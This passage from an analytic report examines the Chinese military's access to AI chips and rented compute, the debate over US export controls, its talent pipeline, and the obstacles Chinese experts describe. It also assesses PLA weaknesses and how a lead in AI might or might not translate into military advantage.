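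NUDT, the PLA university, awarded by far the largest contract in the WireScreen records, 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a computing cluster with 474 nodes, or linked servers. That is more than all the priced AI contracts in CSET's 2020 collection combined. WireScreen's announcement doesn't list the maker of the cluster's chips, so the contract is evidence of the PLA's demand for compute but not necessarily of its access to American chips.

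### Universities and rented computing

Some of the clearest evidence of purchases concerns universities. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington research group that studies illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million in all.

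These buyers are not the PLA, and their military ties vary. One case C4ADS describes is a medical AI project at Peking University, which has only indirect ties to the defense industry. In a later analysis, C4ADS (2026) said its figures almost certainly understate the flow of restricted chips into China, because it counted only chips named in the documents. It also found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

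A newer case involves a university with much closer military ties. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reported for Reuters that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought two H200s, which are more advanced than the H100, for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) in October 2026. The university researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, but the chips were for its management school.

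The university's cybersecurity school rented chips instead. In January it awarded two contracts, each giving it seven months' access to a server with eight H200s for about 441,000 yuan, which is about the price of one H200. If renting is that cheap, a count of purchases can miss most of a buyer's access to compute.

PLA units also rent computing time. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request for 10 million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 GPUs. According to WireScreen, the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded a framework contract for GPU time worth 20 million yuan. Baptista found another institution's supplier charging 10 yuan an hour for a restricted Nvidia chip. At that price, the framework contract would cover two million chip-hours, or about 230 chips running nonstop for a year. The estimate is very rough, since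 the PLA may not use the full amount and the price could be quite different, but it is more than twice the number of chips in *Silicon Twist*.

Rented computing is also harder to police. The military can send its work to chips already in a Chinese data center, which leaves no shipment for customs officers to stop. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia, and the US Commerce Department issued rules against this in November 2026.

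### The move toward Huawei chips

CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips of Chinese design in the 2020 records, but by 2025 the PLA was placing such orders. The Jamestown Foundation describes a private company, 100 Trust, that builds its hardware mainly around processors from the Chinese electronics company Huawei and has won contracts worth tens of millions of yuan from the PLA and other defense buyers. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA requires domestic technology in many of its requests.

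The supply of Chinese-made chips is growing too. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that China's existing chipmaking machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies, the pieces of silicon that go into AI chips, in 2026. Huawei's chips are still worse than Nvidia's. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in its 2026 annual report that China also trails in memory, chipmaking tools and the kind of software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia chips. A research team that has written its programs for Nvidia's software has a reason to keep asking for Nvidia chips even when it could get Huawei's.

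### The dispute over chip controls

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that the PLA doesn't need American chips and "simply can't rely" on them because of the security risk. John Rizzo, a company spokesman, said in The New York Times that advanced AI systems run on 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA requested in WireScreen's records. He also said that China has enough chips of its own for all its military needs, "with millions to spare".

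Nvidia has a lot of money at stake, but its point about numbers is fair. The documented purchases show that buyers linked to the military can get American chips, but they don't show that these buyers have many. Nobody could train a leading AI model on the chips in these records, and McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't establish the scale of the PLA's use.

However, a military doesn't need 100,000 chips to use a model that somebody else trained. Sixteen H100s are enough for a laboratory to run the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it asked for. Four servers of A100s, which a PLA cyber unit requested in January 2024, are enough to crack many passwords. The repeated requests for American chips, years after the controls began, also suggest that the chips are of some use to the PLA.

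The small numbers are also a problem for supporters of the controls. If a few dozen chips are enough for many military uses, the controls can make chips more expensive and slower to get, but they probably can't stop the Chinese military from getting them. Costello's evidence is consistent with this.

The stronger argument for the controls, made by McFaul and Bresnick, is that slowing China's commercial laboratories will also slow the PLA. Those laboratories produce China's best models and do need very large numbers of chips. Recent sales give a sense of the difference in scale. In January 2026 the Trump administration began allowing some H200 exports to China case by case. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that opposes the sales, reported in July that the official in charge had told Congress of "very few shipments". But Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips in China in the third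 quarter, according to *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026). At the price Northwestern Polytechnical paid, that would be about 39,000 chips. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

This indirect effect has limits. The PLA can keep using any open model that Chinese companies have already released. Chinese companies also reportedly improve their models through distillation, which means training them on the outputs of stronger American models, and chip controls don't prevent that. PLA researchers like DeepSeek partly because it needs less compute and can run on Huawei chips. So the controls may delay the PLA's access to better models, but this evidence doesn't show by how much.

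Critics of the controls think they backfire by speeding up China's own chipmaking. Huang argued that shutting Nvidia out would hand the Chinese market to its Chinese rivals, while continued sales would keep customers dependent on American technology. Huawei's growth fits this argument, but some of that growth would probably have happened without the controls, because Beijing was already pushing for self-sufficiency and has recently tried to limit how many foreign chips Chinese AI laboratories use. Fedasiuk and Torres instead see Huawei's output as a reason to tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

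The commission called China's gap in compute "substantial" and attributed it largely to the controls. This and Rizzo's claim that the PLA has enough domestic chips can both be true, because the PLA's known projects need relatively few chips, while the companies that train China's leading models need as many as they can get.

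## Trained people, known weaknesses, and whether AI brings military advantage

Purchasing records can't show whether the PLA has people who can build and run the systems it buys, or whether those systems would help it in a war. To learn more, CSET researchers have counted the graduates who join China's defense industry and read what Chinese defense experts write for one another. In September 2026, CSET's Andrew Lohn addressed the broader question of how an advantage in AI could lead to victory.

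### Graduates and doctorates

Ryan Fedasiuk and Emily Weinstein's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* (CSET, 2020) uses employment data on the 2019 graduates of 45 elite Chinese universities. State-owned defense companies hired about 6,000 graduates directly from 29 of these universities, far more of them with advanced degrees than with bachelor's degrees. Three quarters of the recruits, or about 4,500, came from the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which bought the two H200 chips, is one of the seven.

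Fedasiuk and Weinstein also went through Ministry of Education lists of joint training projects between companies and universities. In 2018 and 2019, thirteen American technology companies, including Google, Intel and Microsoft, set up projects with the Seven Sons. Most of the projects trained faculty or developed courses in machine learning, big data and chip design. CSET concluded that such companies may be unintentionally helping China's military modernize.

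The 6,000 figure is too low as a count of new defense workers because it leaves out graduates who joined the PLA or the private companies that sell to it. It also includes people the defense groups hired to design ships, engines and missiles, so the number of new AI specialists is much lower than 6,000.

CSET later compared the wider supply of scientists. Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (2021), projected that by 2025 Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, compared with about 40,000 at American universities. If international students were left out of the American figure, the Chinese figure would be more than three times as large.

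CSET projected that science doctorates would grow by more than half in China and by almost a fifth in the United States between 2019 and 2025. Later totals for all subjects suggest that this was about right for China and too high for the United States. China's Ministry of Education counted about 63,000 new doctorates in 2019 and 87,000 in 2023, a rise of nearly 40 percent. Over the same years, the US Survey of Earned Doctorates recorded a rise of about 4 percent, from 56,000 to 58,000.

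The number of doctorates is a poor measure of quality, and Fedasiuk, Loera Martinez and Puglisi point out that a country's supply of talent depends heavily on how good its universities are. Counts that leave out international students can also mislead, because many of those students stay in the United States. In *How Global Talent Pathways Shape U.S. STEM Award Achievement* (2026), Thinnyun, Beavan and Arnold studied 550 winners of prizes such as the Nobel and the Turing Award. Nearly half of the American winners were immigrants, most of whom had first arrived as students, postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars. Visa suspensions and entry restrictions now threaten those routes.

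All this is reasonable evidence of how many advanced systems a country's laboratories and companies could develop over the next decade or two, but poor evidence of military skill. A naval officer's ability to notice that the software has mistaken a ferry for a landing ship depends on training and exercises, which a large supply of engineers doesn't guarantee.

### What Chinese experts say is wrong

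CSET's first study of Chinese expert writing on military AI was Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020). He examined what the experts hoped AI would do for the PLA and found that they also worried about unintended escalation.

In a larger 2024 study, Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and closely analyzed the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry employees wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead. One group at Tsinghua University wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement.

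| Obstacle | What the authors describe | Remedies they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Some military records exist only on paper, and China has no recent combat data | Algorithms that learn from small samples; help from commercial data companies |
| Sensors | Chinese sensors are well below the best foreign ones, and underwater sensors are weak | Industrial subsidies; large numbers of sensors to make up for quality |
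| Communications | Jamming can cut drone links, and long-range links barely work underwater | More autonomy; 5G and networks that reorganize themselves |
| Network security | An enemy could alter training data or algorithms without anyone noticing | Systems that trust no user or device by default; blockchain |
| Standards and testing | Developers build systems separately, and nobody can test a weapon in every situation | Shared standards, test datasets and dedicated test sites |

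The most distinctive problem is data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and the authors complain that its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. A model trained on exercises may fail when a real enemy behaves differently. Some of them argue that even combat data would be hard to label and use, because in the confusion of battle nobody can be sure what a sensor detected.

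Bresnick thinks the problems with data, sensors, standards and testing may be especially serious for China. The American military seems to have the other problems too, including the difficulty of trusting systems that can't explain their recommendations.

Most of the authors he cites also feared that AI would make war between nuclear powers more likely. They warned that a biased or unreliable system could raise a false alarm, that officers could rely too heavily on its advice, and that humans could lose control of an autonomous weapon. Some worried that cyberattacks on the systems that command nuclear weapons might lead a country to strike first. The authors still tended to favor developing military AI because they saw it as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

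Bresnick's search method makes it harder to tell how common these fears are among Chinese experts. He searched titles and abstracts for seven pairs of keywords, six of which combined an AI term with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability". Articles found this way were bound to discuss escalation more than Chinese military writing in general does. The study is good evidence that the fears appear in print, including in PLA-run journals, but it can't show that most Chinese officers share them.

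### Whether the experts exaggerate

Chinese authors might have reasons to describe the PLA as weak. An engineer who wants a grant, for example, has an incentive to say that Chinese technology is behind. The most pessimistic article on sensors fits this suspicion. Its author is vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance, and he recommends that the government fund companies that develop sensor materials.

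Alternatively, the authors may have been repeating American worries. Researchers everywhere complain that neural networks are opaque and easy to fool, and the Chinese articles often draw on American examples. One article discusses a 2011 cyberattack at the Nevada air base from which the United States controlled Predator and Reaper drones.

Both objections weaken the general complaints more than the specific ones. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy could hardly have learned from American journals that parts of the Chinese military keep data on paper. Censorship also gives authors a reason to understate the PLA's problems, since criticizing it can damage a career. Bresnick adds that the authors were writing mainly for other Chinese experts, who would be hard to mislead. But not all of them would have known about the most advanced secret projects.

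The PLA's own purchasing partly supports the articles' claims. In 2023 and 2024, it requested software to combine data from different sensors and to recognize submarines by sonar. The articles had described both tasks as weaknesses, and military planners apparently considered these problems real enough to pay for solutions. But the articles are now at least four years old, and the PLA may have solved some of the problems since.

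### Whether the PLA could use AI well in a war

The PLA has more to show than it did in 2022. According to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a PLA parade in September 2025 featured ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous jets that fly alongside piloted aircraft. The parade showed that the machines exist, but not how well a unit could fight with them.

The most recent broad assessment comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, drew partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt with the PLA directly. They found that the PLA had improved almost across the board but could still perform badly in several ways:

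- A military commander and a political commissar share authority in PLA units, which could cause disagreement and slow decisions in combat.
- The PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and attacking targets that nobody planned for in advance.
- The services would probably have trouble fighting together in a major war.
- Submarine warfare and the hunt for enemy submarines remain an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy.
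- Corruption may have led to defective weapons, fabricated maintenance records and false training certificates.

AI could help with some of these problems. Dynamic targeting needs faster target recognition, and many of the PLA's requests are for that capability. But software can't settle a dispute between a commander and a commissar. Corruption could also make the software worse, because a model that predicts equipment failures from fabricated maintenance records will give bad predictions.

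Jones and colleagues looked for weaknesses to counter studies that concentrate on Chinese strengths, so their list isn't a balanced estimate of how the PLA would perform. Their interviewees had also observed the PLA only in peacetime encounters. One of the clearest weaknesses, difficulty supplying forces far from home, would matter much less around Taiwan, where the CSIS researchers consider the Chinese threat particularly serious.

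Purges of senior officers have added to the doubts. In January 2026 China announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes them as the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. By August the commission consisted of Xi and one career discipline inspector.

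Lim argues that the purges and the enthusiasm for AI both arise because Xi doesn't fully trust his commanders. The PLA's official newspaper nevertheless continues to publish assurances that humans will stay in charge. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles and found that the number giving the human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513, so these assurances became somewhat more common even as a share of AI coverage.

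These counts come from keyword searches of a newspaper that prints nothing without official approval. As Lim says, they show the position the institution has committed itself to, not what officers privately think. They also can't show how much authority PLA units give to software. Lim's explanation of Xi's motives is plausible, and it fits CSET's finding that decision support appeals to the PLA partly because it distrusts its officers' judgment. But Xi was already pushing for intelligentization in 2017, long before these purges, and the hope of overtaking the United States would be enough to explain that push.

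Inexperienced commanders are likely to need AI advice more and be less able to tell when it is wrong. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study (Burdette et al., 2026), recommends that the American military use AI in ways that take advantage of mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command. Mission command, which means telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, would be difficult for an army that is purging its commanders and pairing them with commissars.

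### How better AI could lead to victory

Lohn argues in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026) that winning an AI race does not guarantee a military benefit, because the benefit depends on several conditions, any of which may not be met. A country must first develop and deploy the technology, which must then provide a specific competitive advantage. The country also needs a theory of victory, meaning an account of how that advantage leads to success even though the adversary is trying to prevent it.

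Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and other fields. Depending on the case, AI's effect can be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. He expects it to be decisive in few cases in practice, because other bottlenecks and the adversary's countermeasures limit its effect. A lead in AI may also be too small and too brief to decide much.

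Lohn then describes six theories of victory, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Under cooperation, countries share the gains from AI instead of fighting over them. Dominance means a stronger competitor can impose its will on a weaker one, and Lohn identifies it as the main American approach to AI. Denial means preventing an adversary from reaching its goals, for example through export controls on chips.

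Military strategists use some of the same terms for war itself. NSI's *U.S. Military Theories of Victory for a War with the People's Republic* (2024) summarizes a talk on RAND research that lists five theories of victory: dominance, denial, devaluing, brinkmanship and cost-imposition. Dominance leaves the enemy physically unable to fight, while the other four persuade it to stop when it could still fight. Denial convinces the enemy that it can't achieve its objective, and devaluing convinces it that the objective isn't worth fighting for.

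In *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others* (War on the Rocks, 2024), Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga recommend denial for a war over Taiwan. They reject dominance because a nuclear power can still destroy the winner after losing the conventional war. They also advise against using military force to hurt China until it gives up, since it would be hard to find targets that hurt enough without provoking escalation.

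AI has a fairly clear use in denial. If China sent an invasion fleet across the strait, the United States and its partners would have to sink enough transports to stop Beijing from landing and supplying an army. Software could pick out the transports among decoys and civilian ships, and keep two missiles from going to the same target. If a quarter of the missiles would otherwise go to decoys or to ships already sinking, perfect software would raise the number of useful shots per 100 missiles from 75 to 100, an increase of one third. That advantage is substantial, but it can't make up for a shortage of missiles, and China would respond with better decoys and more jamming.

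The United States may not need better AI than China's to gain an advantage. Ships crossing a narrow strait are exposed, so good target recognition on both sides could hurt the invader more than the defender. It would also endanger American surface ships near Taiwan, which would make submarines more valuable to the United States. The Chinese navy's weakness against submarines would then be a serious problem for an invasion, and Jones and colleagues urge Washington to build more cheap underwater drones. Because of that weakness, sonar software that worked just well enough could help China a great deal, even if American models were better in every other respect.

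A coalition would have to share data and decisions as well as weapons. In *Coalition Operations* (2026), Probasco, Mayo and Kahn found that the main obstacles to using AI decision support among allies are political or bureaucratic, so better models would do little to remove them.

### A gap of months between models

The United States has the better AI models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Kimi is the best model whose weights anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a larger gap for cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, so the gap between the best American and Chinese laboratories could be wider or narrower.

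Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, distinguish at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to invent better AI and another to integrate AI into national security organizations. Goldman and Grossman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, similarly argue that militaries gain an advantage from the whole process of collecting data, building models and putting them into military systems.

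That process can easily take longer than three months. Before a unit can use a new model, the military has to approve it for secure networks, connect it to sensors and weapons, test it and train people to use it. CSET describes the American approval process, known as Authorization to Operate, as a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly. Suppose the Pentagon took 18 months to field a new model and the PLA took 12. Even if American labs built a model three months before Chinese labs matched it, the PLA would field its version three months earlier. These delays are invented, and nobody outside the two militaries knows the real ones, but the example shows that a small lead in developing models doesn't determine which military fields them first.

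Much military AI also has little to do with the leading language models. A system that recognizes submarines by their sound needs sonar recordings, and no chatbot company has many of those. A small drone can't carry the hardware to run the largest models. The gap in models probably matters most in cyber operations, where a military can use a better model against an enemy's software without first building a new weapon.
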